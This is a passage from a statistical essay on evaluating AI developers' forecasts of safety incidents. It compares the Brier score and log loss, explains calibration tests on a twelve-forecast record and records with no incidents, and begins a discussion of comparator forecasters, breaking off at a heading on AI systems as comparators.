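| 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 5% | 0.001600 | 0.0247 |
| 10% | 0.008100 | 0.0713 |

If an event's true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same expected Brier score because their absolute errors are equal. Log loss also depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability. Its expected excess over a forecast of 1% is more than five times as large for 0.1% as for 1.9%. Developers still can't safely exaggerate risks under log loss. A tenfold overestimate adds about five times as much expected loss as a tenfold underestimate, because a forecast of 10% slightly increases the loss on each of the many occasions when nothing happens.

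Serafini and colleagues point out that, because the Brier score squares errors, a forecast of zero for any event with a chance below 50% has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance of an incident is 1%, a developer who calls it impossible will on average score better than one who says 2.5%. They illustrate the two scores with a true chance of 0.1%, which is comparable to one estimate of the chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, made in the days before one struck. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a medical example in which a patient's true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has a better expected score than one of 25%, though most doctors would rather have the 25% prediction.

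The scores differ in this way because they reflect different decisions. Regulators might delay a release when the forecast risk exceeds a threshold, which could be 1% for one regulator, 5% for another and 50% for a third. A regulator with a low threshold thinks that missing an incident is far worse than delaying a harmless release. If the threshold is *c*, each missed incident counts as a loss of 1 − *c* and each needless delay as a loss of *c*. Adding up these losses over all possible thresholds, with a weight on each threshold, gives a proper score, and the weights determine which score it is.

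The Brier score gives equal weight to all decision thresholds, while log loss gives each threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. With log loss, a threshold of 1% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. With the Brier score, thresholds below 5% together have only a twentieth of the total weight. If regulators would delay a release over a 1% or 5% risk of serious harm, the Brier score mostly reflects how forecasts perform at thresholds they would not use.

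### Forecasts of zero, and what a floor does

If an event happens after a developer gave it a probability of 0%, the log loss for that forecast is infinite, because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The developer's total and mean log loss are then infinite too, however good the other forecasts were. Similarly, suppose a gambler stakes all his money on every question, split between "yes" and "no" in proportion to his forecast. If he puts nothing on "yes" and the answer is yes, he loses everything and has no money left to bet on later questions.

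An infinite score is fair for a claim of certainty that turns out to be false, but it's awkward in practice because a forecast of 0% may be a rounded 0.2%, or the person resolving the question may have made a mistake. Evaluators therefore often set a floor, for example by scoring any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens.

Applying the floor in this way makes the score improper. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of an incident is 0.2%. If it reports 0.2%, its expected log loss is 0.0144. If it reports 0%, it loses nothing when there is no incident, and the floor limits its loss to 6.91 when there is one, so its expected log loss is 0.0138. With a floor of 0.1%, reporting 0% gives a lower expected loss than reporting the true belief whenever that belief is below about 0.27%. With a floor of 1%, the threshold rises to about 2.7%, which would include the two 2% forecasts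 in the twelve-forecast record. Ye and colleagues, who used a floor of 0.1% in some of their experiments, acknowledge that their floored log score is not exactly proper.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by limiting the forecasts instead of the penalty. If the lowest permitted forecast is 0.1%, the evaluator scores a forecast of 0% as 0.1% whether or not the event happens. When nothing happens, the developer then gets the same small loss as it would for a forecast of 0.1%, so it gains nothing by saying zero. This score is proper but no longer strictly proper. A developer who believes the probability is 0.01% does equally well with any forecast from 0% to 0.1%, so the evaluator can't tell which probability in that range the developer believes. That would be a serious problem for forecasts of very unlikely catastrophes, and an evaluator who wants such forecasts should set the limit lower.

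### Calibration, discrimination and hard questions

A mean score combines several things that an evaluator would like to know separately. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them for the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His method starts by grouping together all the forecasts with the same stated probability. The mean Brier score is then

calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

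To find the calibration error, take the gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, square it, and average over all the forecasts. For discrimination, do the same with the gap between each group's share and the overall base rate. The uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can reduce it. (Murphy called the calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".)

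The flat forecaster (10% every time) and the low forecaster (3% or 0.5%) from the earlier example of 100 releases show how this works.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecaster | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Low forecaster | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Twelve-forecast record | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.156 |

The flat forecaster has a slightly better mean score and a lower log loss (0.325 versus 0.355). Judged by these means alone, the two look about equally good. The split shows that the low forecaster discriminated perfectly, but its calibration error slightly outweighed that advantage.

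Real forecasters can show a milder form of the same fault. Brier reported on 85 experimental rain forecasts. It rained in 7% of the periods given a probability below 20%, and in 50% of those given a probability of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high forecasts were much too high.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a short proof that any proper score is the sum of a calibration term and a term for how well the groups separate events from non-events. For log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the Brier score's squared gaps. In the twelve-forecast record, the mean log loss of 0.513 is the calibration error (0.238) minus the discrimination (0.288) plus the uncertainty (0.562), up to rounding.

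With only twelve forecasts, though, the split is very weak evidence about calibration. The developer forecast 60% only once, and the event happened, so the observed share for that group is 100% and the gap is 40 points. A single outcome can only give a share of 0% or 100%, so some gap was inevitable. Even if all twelve forecasts had equalled the true probabilities, the calibration error would have averaged 0.064, more than the 0.058 in the record.

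The discrimination figure is unreliable for the same reason. Subtracting it from the uncertainty gives 0.097, which suggests that the developer could have achieved that score by rescaling its forecasts, but this assumes that the pattern in twelve outcomes would repeat. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such estimates are too optimistic.

#### A good score doesn't prove calibration

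Suppose a developer repeatedly forecasts 0.1% for events whose true chance is 1%. It understates every risk tenfold, but its expected mean Brier score is 0.00998, where lower is better. Another developer forecasts 50% for events whose true chance is 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its expected score is 0.25, about 25 times higher, because the outcomes it forecasts are harder to predict.

Hoessly shows the same thing with simulations based on American health-survey data, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. When he predicted osteoporosis by adding ten percentage points to each person's true risk, the median Brier score was 0.064. When he predicted smoking using each person's true risk, the median was 0.168.

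The Brier score also doesn't show whether a forecaster's errors all go the same way. In another of Hoessly's simulations, one set of predictions was too high by ten points almost every time, and another was off by ten points in a random direction. The median Brier score was 0.176 for both, although the first set overestimated the average risk by nearly ten points and the second set's average was correct. A developer that always underestimates its risks could therefore have the same score as one whose errors cancel out, so an evaluator has to check calibration directly to tell them apart.

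For the same reason, a bad score doesn't prove that a developer forecasts badly. If every probability in the twelve-forecast record had been exactly right, the expected mean would still have been 0.102 for the Brier score and 0.338 for log loss. The actual scores, 0.156 and 0.513, are worse, but chance alone could produce scores this bad, and a calibration test is needed to estimate how likely that would be. A developer may also have lacked information that would have improved its forecasts. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's expected shortfall into one part due to evidence it didn't find and another due to misjudging the evidence it had. The mean score doesn't separate the two.

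Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. If one company forecasts mostly remote catastrophes and another mostly minor incidents, ranking them by mean score would favor the first because of the events it chose to forecast.

Weather forecasters try to adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which measures how much a forecaster improved on a reference forecast. If the reference is the base rate of 25%, its mean Brier score is 0.188. The twelve-forecast record has a mean score of 0.156, which is 17% lower. This isn't a fair test of the developer, because the reference, like the flat forecaster, uses a base rate that was known only after the outcomes.

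Skill scores are also generally improper. Suppose an evaluator divides the developer's Brier score on each question by the score of a reference forecast of 10%. The reference scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes a squared error count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A developer who believes the chance is 20% would then get its best expected score by forecasting 0.3%.

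Dividing the developer's average score by the reference's average after many independent forecasts does much less harm. Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing that the gain from misstating a probability then becomes negligible, but safety records are too short to rely on this. Subtracting the reference's score is better because the developer can't influence that score, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best to report.

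### Choosing between the scores beforehand

The main argument for log loss is that safety forecasts mostly involve small probabilities, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% may determine whether a company needs another safeguard. The Brier score barely reflects that difference. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a guide to choosing measures for medical imaging, warns that rare events have little effect on the Brier score, so a naive system can get the better score. Serafini and colleagues lean towards the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk. Log loss is also convenient for comparing two forecasters, because the difference between their totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

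The advantage of the Brier score is that no single question can add more than 1 point. One event forecast at 0.01% would add 9.2 to a developer's log loss, more than the total for the whole twelve-forecast record. The developer may deserve that penalty if the event really happened, but if the arbitrator misread an ambiguous incident report, the mistake would ruin the developer's record. The Brier score also needs no floor, which is why *RCProb* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, reports it alongside log loss. It is also easier to explain to a board or a legislator because it is just an average of squared errors.

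Neither score suits everyone who might use the forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that a forecaster who does well on one proper score, such as the Brier score, may still serve some decision-makers badly. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom has the better Brier score but does worse on another proper score. An evaluator therefore has to judge which errors matter most.

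For discrete safety events, log loss is the better main score if the evaluator limits the permitted forecasts and can resolve questions reliably. The Brier score is a useful secondary check. When the two scores conflict, the reason is often one or two very low forecasts, which the evaluator can review.

The evaluator should name the main score before the outcomes are known, because the choice can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose a rival answered the same twelve questions and gave the same forecasts as the developer, except that it gave 0.5% to the event the developer put at 5%, and 30% to the event the developer put at 20%.

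| | Mean log loss | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.513 | 0.156 |
| Rival | 0.671 | 0.150 |

The developer does better on log loss, but the rival does better on the Brier score. Anyone who chose the score after seeing this table could decide who won and give a good reason for either choice. The registered forecast should therefore specify the main score and any details that could change the result, including the lowest and highest permitted forecasts and how much each question counts towards the average.

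## Testing calibration with a dozen outcomes

The developer in the twelve-forecast record scored worse than it would have on average if all its probabilities had been right. A calibration test estimates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The usual tools come from fields with thousands of outcomes, such as machine learning, and are unreliable on a record this short.

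### Reliability diagrams and binned error

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. With plenty of data, a calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. But the record here fills six bins, most of which hold two or three forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed share |
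|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The plotted line would zigzag from zero to 33%, back to zero, up to 50%, and so on. With so few outcomes in each bin, none of these points could have landed on the diagonal.

Binned calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. The error for this forecast record is 0.21, or 21 percentage points, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same twelve probabilities would get 0.18 on average. The error is positive even under perfect calibration because noise in the observed shares inflates the measured gap (*V-ECE*, 2026). Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call this a "noise floor" and prove that it remains however many forecasts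 accumulate, if the bins keep getting narrower and the number of forecasts in each stays limited.

The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the record's error is 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.18 a calibrated forecaster would average. With five bins it is 0.10, better than the calibrated average of 0.14. In these figures, a forecast on the boundary between two bins counts toward the higher one. Counting it toward the lower one changes the ten-bin error from 0.20 to 0.15. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that an analyst can fudge the results this way, intentionally or not, which is especially worrying when regulators want one standard for everybody.

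Statisticians have partial remedies for small samples. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that subtracting an estimate of the noise greatly reduces the number of outcomes needed to measure calibration error. But that estimate comes from the variation within each bin, and two of the record's bins contain only one forecast, so they have no variation to measure. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size, which suggests using very few bins for twelve forecasts.

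Formal tests that rely on bins have the same problem. The chi-square test squares each bin's gap between observed and expected events, divides by the variance and adds up the results. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, explains that the test's standard reference distribution holds only if the bins are large, and fails when each observation has its own bin. If one of the record's two events forecast at 2% had happened, that bin alone would have added 23.5 to the statistic. According to the standard tables, the chance of such a total is less than one in 1,000, but the real chance of an event in that bin, if the forecasts were right, is 4%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the best-known binned test in medicine.

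A calibration test that sorts forecasts into bins can fail even a perfect forecaster. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) simulated a test that sorts two people's forecasts into five bins each, giving 25 combinations. A forecaster who always picked the bin containing the true probability passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 outcomes, and 85% with a million.

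### Counting the events

The simplest test without bins compares the number of events that occurred with the number the forecasts imply. The twelve probabilities add up to 1.79 expected events, and three occurred.

If all the probabilities were equal, the count would follow the familiar binomial distribution. When they differ, it follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which an evaluator can work out by adding one forecast at a time. Start with no forecasts and a 100% chance of zero events. After adding a forecast of *p*, the new chance of *k* events is

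(1 − *p*) × (old chance of *k*) + *p* × (old chance of *k* − 1).

Doing this twelve times gives the exact distribution for the record.

| Number of events | Chance if every forecast was right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 31.8% |
| 2 | 33.1% |
| 3 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 5 or more | 1.2% |

The chance of three or more events is 24%, so the count is poor evidence that the developer understated its risks. At the customary 5% level, the test would have rejected the forecasts as too low only if at least five events had occurred. It could not have shown that the developer was too pessimistic, because even zero events had an 11% chance.

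The exact calculation matters with so few events. The usual shortcut is to divide the excess of 1.21 events by the standard deviation of 1.11 and look up the result on a bell curve, which gives 14% instead of the exact 24%.

This test checks only what Van Calster and colleagues call mean calibration, which is whether the predicted total of events agrees with the observed total. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes this agreement as a minimal "sanity check" that forecasters of very different quality can pass, though one who fails it over a long series is clearly doing something wrong.

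### Testing the Brier score and the log loss

An evaluator can also compare a score with what it would have been on average if the forecasts were right. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test of this kind for the Brier score in 1986. If a forecast of *p* is right, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), and these add up to 1.22 for the record. The actual total was 1.87. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives

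*z* = (Σ(*y* − *p*)²  −  Σ*p*(1 − *p*)) / √(Σ(1 − 2*p*)²*p*(1 − *p*)) = 0.647 / 0.695 = 0.93,

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and notes that *z* approximately follows the standard normal distribution when the forecasts are calibrated. A value above about 1.64 would happen by chance 5% of the time, so 0.93 is unremarkable.

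The same test works with the log loss. If a forecast is right, its expected loss is the entropy of the event, and the twelve entropies add up to 4.05. The actual total loss was 6.15. The variance of each loss is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which gives a standard deviation of 1.98 for the total. So *z* is (6.15 − 4.05)/1.98, or about 1.06.

With twelve forecasts, the bell curve is only a rough guide for these scores too, but an evaluator can calculate the p-values exactly. Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers. A computer can score every set and add up the probabilities of those that score at least as badly as the real one. The exact p-values are 18% for the Brier score and 16% for log loss, close to the 18% and 14% from the bell curve. For longer records, the evaluator can simulate outcomes from the forecasts. Seismologists do this with a test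 described in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009). The test rejects a forecast if less than 2.5% of the simulated sets score as badly as the real earthquakes did.

A statistical test can still detect bad forecasts in a short record. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied Spiegelhalter's test to several methods of forecasting whether repeated experiments would give significant results. On 21 social-science studies, four of the methods had *z* values between 3.4 and 7.2. But all four made large errors, with mean Brier scores above 0.27, when forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On 18 economics experiments, where the Brier scores were better, only two of five methods had *z* values above 1.64.

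### Faults the tests can and cannot detect

The count test misses errors that cancel. Suppose a developer forecasts 10% when the true probability is 20%, and equally often forecasts 90% when it is 80%. The forecasts still give the right expected number of events, so the count test can't detect the errors. Both score tests can, because overconfidence at either end of the scale makes the scores worse on average than they would be if the forecasts were correct.

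Most safety forecasts are well below 50%, though, and in that range the score tests also miss errors that cancel out. If a developer says 5% for risks that are really 10%, and 10% for as many risks that are really 5%, the two errors almost cancel in both tests. Both tests also miss errors in forecasts of exactly 50%, because those forecasts get the same score whatever happens. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that Spiegelhalter's test assesses only overall calibration, and proposes a weighted version for people who care more about some levels of risk than others.

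| Fault | Count | Spiegelhalter's test | Log-loss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks understated, forecasts below 50% | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |
| 10% said for 20%, and 90% for 80%, equally often | Misses | Can detect | Can detect |
| 5% said for 10%, and 10% for 5%, equally often | Misses | Almost misses | Almost misses |
| 50% said for 80% | Can detect | Misses | Misses |
| An event happens after a forecast near zero | Almost misses | Weak response | Strong response |

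To see how the last row works, suppose the developer had given 0.1% instead of 5% to the most surprising event in the record. The chance of three or more events would fall only from 24% to 23%. Spiegelhalter's *z* would rise from 0.93 to 1.18, but the log-loss *z* would rise from 1.06 to 3.28.

Real earthquake forecasts have failed in this way. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, checked twelve forecasts against past Italian earthquakes. Only three earthquakes from 1988 to 1992 were large enough to count, but they were enough to reject one forecast, which had given a very low probability to an earthquake where one of the three struck. Another forecast had treated a magnitude above 6.25 as impossible in part of western Sicily, where a magnitude 6.39 earthquake struck in 1968. That earthquake made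 the forecast's log loss infinite, so no further test was necessary.

The log-loss test can also pass a developer that overstates risk. Forecasts of 20% imply a worse average score than forecasts of 5%, so a developer that exaggerates small risks will usually score better than its own forecasts imply. It will easily pass if the evaluator rejects only scores that are worse than expected. Werner and colleagues fixed this by comparing the score only with scores from simulations that had the same number of earthquakes as actually occurred. This stricter test rejected four forecasts for 1998 to 2002, while the ordinary test rejected one.

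The same method can test the number of events in the twelve-forecast record separately from which events happened. The chance of three or more events was 24%. Given exactly three events, the chance of a log loss at least as bad as the developer's was 38%. Neither result was especially surprising.

The three tests overlap, so three unremarkable results should not count as three separate points in the developer's favour. If the twelve forecasts were right, the total Brier score and total log loss would have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and nearly 0.8 with the count. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) found a similar overlap in earthquake forecasting, where the count and log-likelihood tests measure essentially the same thing in practice because the likelihood depends heavily on the number of earthquakes.

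A cumulative test can pick up some of the errors that cancel. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and keep a running total of observed minus expected events. A long climb or fall means that a range of forecasts is too low or too high, even if another range offsets the error. With equal forecasts grouped, the record's running total goes from −0.04 after the 2% forecasts to 0.81, 0.51, 1.11, 0.81 and 1.21. Its highest and lowest points are 1.25 events apart, or 1.13 standard deviations of the final total. In large samples, a calibrated forecaster would average 1.60 standard deviations. Twelve forecasts are too few to rely on that benchmark, but the record shows no sign of large errors that cancel between its low and high forecasts.

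All the p-values above assume that one event doesn't make another more likely. Earthquakes violate this assumption. Werner and colleagues found that the number of large Italian earthquakes in a five-year period averaged 8.55 with a variance of 23.73, almost three times what independent events would give. One of the forecasts failed the count test in four of five ten-year periods when they assumed independence, and in none when they allowed for the extra variation. The passes are weak evidence for the forecast because they estimated that variation partly from the same earthquakes, and the failures are weak evidence against it because they depend on assuming independence. If a single flaw in one model had caused all three of the developer's incidents, the count of three would be much weaker evidence about its forecasting than the 24% implies.

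The evaluator also needs to decide in advance when the record ends. An evaluator who repeats the test after each new incident, and stops at the first significant result, will reject calibrated developers too often. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2023) describes a way to monitor continuously with a statistic called an e-value. An e-value can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. An e-value of 20 therefore counts as a p-value of at most 5%, whenever the evaluator stops.

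### How far the developer may have understated its risks

An evaluator could truthfully write that the record showed "no significant miscalibration", but a developer whose true risks were twice the stated ones would usually pass the same tests. A board member might still read the statement as a finding that the forecasts were good. Estimating how far the true risks could be from the stated ones is more useful.

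Let *r* be the ratio of true to stated risk, and assume for now that it is the same for every forecast. If *r* is 1, the developer was right. If *r* is 2, each event was twice as likely as it said. The expected number of events is then 1.79*r*, and the Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, makes the probability of seeing three proportional to

*r*³*e*^(−1.79*r*).

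A Bayesian estimate combines this with a prior, which describes what the evaluator believed about *r* before seeing the outcomes. One reasonable choice is the Gamma(2, 2) distribution, whose density is proportional to *re*^(−2*r*). Its mean is 1, and it puts 95% of the probability between 0.12 and 2.79. This would suit an evaluator who expects the developer to be about right but thinks it could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

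Multiplying the two expressions gives *r*⁴*e*^(−3.79*r*), which is a Gamma(5, 3.79) distribution. Its average is 1.32, and its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 2.70. The lower end of the interval has risen a lot, while the upper end has hardly moved. The twelve outcomes make it unlikely that the developer greatly exaggerated its risks, but they do almost nothing to rule out that it understated them by a factor of two and a half. The probability that it understated them at all rose from 41% to 67%, and the probability that the true risks were at least double the forecasts rose from 9% to 13%.

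The result depends on the prior, so the evaluator should show more than one.

| Prior belief about *r* | 95% interval before | 95% interval after | Chance that risks were understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| About right, with wide doubt: Gamma(2, 2) | 0.12–2.79 | 0.43–2.70 | 67% |
| About right, with narrow doubt: Gamma(10, 10) | 0.48–1.71 | 0.59–1.78 | 60% |
| True risks probably about double: Gamma(4, 2) | 0.54–4.38 | 0.74–3.45 | 91% |

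Someone who trusted the developer would still mostly trust it, and a sceptic would remain sceptical, which is the right result with so little evidence. The table also shows how much of each conclusion comes from the prior. An evaluator who wants to avoid priors can use the conventional 95% confidence interval for a Poisson count, which here runs from 0.35 to 4.9.

The Poisson approximation is rough for the larger probabilities. At a ratio of 2.7, the developer's 60% forecast would have a true probability of 162%, which is impossible. The approximation also overstates how much the count varies, so it gives a 27% chance of three or more events when the forecasts are right, instead of the exact 24%.

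A better version multiplies the odds of each event rather than its probability, which keeps every probability below 100%. A 60% probability, for example, is odds of 3 to 2. With the same Gamma(2, 2) prior on the multiplier, a numerical calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.1. At the upper end, the developer's 5% forecasts should have been 14% and its 60% forecast 82%. The two versions nearly agree for small probabilities, so the simple one is good enough when all the forecasts are below about 10%.

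Both versions use only the number of events, not which ones happened, so they miss cancelling errors, just as the count test does. An evaluator should therefore report the log-loss test alongside the interval. A fair summary of the twelve-forecast record would be that three events happened when the forecasts implied 1.79, that it was not surprising which ones happened, and that, starting from the first prior, the true risks were probably between 0.4 and 2.7 times the stated ones.

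### Records with no events

Many developers will have no reportable incidents to show for a year or two, and may offer this as proof that their models are safe. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem in small medical trials where no patient comes to harm. If the risk is *q* in each of *n* independent periods, the chance of no events is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

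*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For twelve periods without an incident, all at equal risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk is 22% per period. A developer with a 22% chance of an incident each month would still get through a year without one about 5% of the time. A common approximation, the rule of three, gives a bound of 3/*n*, or 25% here, but it is meant for samples larger than 30. To bring the bound below 5%, the developer would need 59 periods without an incident.

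Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a few patients that a treatment is harmless, but they find small samples useful when the known risk is high. The cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the 90% upper bound on the risk is 28%, which is enough to justify a larger trial. Similarly, twelve months without a safety event could be evidence against a critic's forecast of a 30% monthly risk, but they can't confirm a developer's forecast of 1%.

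A prior can narrow the range, but the evaluator has to check how much of the reassurance comes from the prior and how much from the outcomes. Suppose the developer forecast a 5% risk for each of the twelve periods, so 0.6 events were expected in total. With the Gamma(2, 2) prior, the 95% upper bound on the risk per period is 12% before any outcomes and 9% after twelve quiet periods. That is much lower than 22%, but most of the reduction comes from the prior.

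*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters at least as much for AI, because the bound rises from 22% to 44% if a developer finds only half its incidents.

The assumption of equal risk also may not hold when each period brings a more capable model. The 22% is still an upper bound on the average risk across the twelve periods, because for a given average, uneven risks make a record with no incidents less likely. But the risk in a single period could be much higher. If a developer released eleven harmless models and a twelfth with a 90% chance of causing an incident, it would still have a one in ten chance of recording no incidents.

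## Comparing a developer with another forecaster over a short series

A calibration test can show that a developer's probabilities were probably wrong, but not whether another forecaster would have done better. The mean score of the twelve-forecast record cannot show this either, because it also depends on how hard the questions were. If a second forecaster, called the comparator, answers the same twelve questions, their difficulty and any unexpected outcomes affect both forecasters' scores, and the evaluator can use the difference between those scores. The comparator can be a person, a panel, a computer system or a simple rule.

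### The lead as a likelihood ratio

Suppose the comparator forecasts 15% for every question. The three events each add 1.897 to its log loss and the nine non-events each add 0.163, for a total of 7.15. The developer's total is 6.15, so it leads by 1.00.

To see what this means, take the probability that each forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. If the forecasters treat the questions as independent, it is the product of the probabilities they gave to the individual outcomes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and total log loss is that sum with the sign reversed. Therefore

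comparator's total log loss − developer's total log loss = ln(*D*/*C*),

where *D* is the probability the developer gave to everything that happened and *C* is the probability the comparator gave to it. *D*/*C* is the likelihood ratio. A lead of 1.00 means a ratio of *e*^1.00, or 2.7 to 1 in the developer's favour. Each question multiplies the ratio by its own factor.

| Developer's forecast | Did the event happen? | Number of forecasts | Factor for each |
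|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 2 | 0.98/0.85 = 1.15 |
| 5% | No | 2 | 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 |
| 5% | Yes | 1 | 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 |
| 10% | No | 3 | 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 |
| 20% | No | 1 | 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 |
| 20% | Yes | 1 | 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 |
| 30% | No | 1 | 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 |
| 60% | Yes | 1 | 0.60/0.15 = 4.00 |
| Product of all twelve | | 12 | 2.7 |

Two questions account for most of this result. If the event given a 5% probability had not happened, the ratio would have been 9.1 to 1. Without the question given a 60% probability, the comparator would have been ahead by about 1.5 to 1.

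Someone who initially gave the developer's and the comparator's probabilities an equal chance of being right should now give the developer's a 73% chance. That calculation assumes that one of the two sets is right. Both are probably wrong, and the ratio only measures which set fitted these outcomes better.

The developer's lead also has a betting interpretation, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) sets out for football forecasts. A gambler starts with $1 and, on each question, places the bet that would make the money grow fastest if the developer's probabilities were right. The bookmaker's odds are based on a probability of 15%. After the twelve questions the gambler has $2.72, and the logarithm of that sum is the developer's lead.

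### Choosing a comparator

The simplest comparator is a constant, but the choice of constant makes a big difference to the result.

| Comparator's forecast for every question | Its total log loss | Developer's lead | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.45 | 3.29 | 27 to 1 |
| 10% | 7.86 | 1.70 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 15% | 7.15 | 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 0.59 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 8.32 | 2.16 | 8.7 to 1 |

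The observed base rate of 25% is the hardest constant forecast to beat. A developer who could choose the constant after seeing the outcomes would choose 5% and claim odds of 27 to 1. The evaluator should therefore fix the constant when the developer registers its forecasts.

A constant forecast of 50% is a common baseline for general questions. Metaculus used it to defend its record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which its community had a mean Brier score of 0.207 and the baseline scored 0.25. That was a fair answer to critics who had called the community's forecasts close to chance. But most safety events don't happen, so a developer could beat this baseline just by knowing that they are rare.

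Last period's rate is less arbitrary than a chosen constant, but last period may have had no events, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite log loss as soon as one happens. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the old record. If there were no events across last year's twelve questions, the comparator's forecast is then 1/14, or 7%. If there were two, it is 3/14, or 21%. On the same twelve forecasts this year, the developer's ratio would be 11 to 1 in the first case and 1.9 to 1 in the second. Because luck in last year's outcomes affects this year's comparison, an average over several years is better where one exists.

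Unlike a constant forecast, an outside panel can give different probabilities to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that people will give probabilities for discrete safety events. The institute asked for the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), and 35% among members of the public.

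An evaluator who borrowed these figures instead of putting the developer's own questions to a panel would risk error. California's threshold for damage is $1 billion, not $100 billion. The institute also reports a 25% chance of such an event by 2031, apparently on the assumption that one happens by 2050. If so, the experts' overall probability for 2031 is 15.5%, and 25% would be the wrong comparator. Another of its questions was about governments restricting the initial release of an AI system. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

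A panel on AI safety events should probably include both superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions about various global risks, but they may differ on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters and machine-learning researchers both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. However, forecasting a test score is quite different from forecasting an incident.

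A rival developer has relevant experience that a panel may lack. Each company would have to forecast the other's incidents as well as its own, so that both answer the same questions. A company should forecast more accurately than its rival on questions about its own models, because it has seen the internal tests. A narrow win on those questions would therefore be weak evidence of skill, and a loss would suggest that the company's inside knowledge is of little use or that it isn't using it.

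Any comparator should submit its forecasts without seeing the developer's. Strähl and Ziegel study forecasters who can learn from one another, and their strictest standard requires each to make the best use of what the others know. That standard suits anyone who wants the best forecast, but it is wrong for an evaluation, because a comparator that copies the developer's numbers will always tie with the developer.

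### AI systems as comparators

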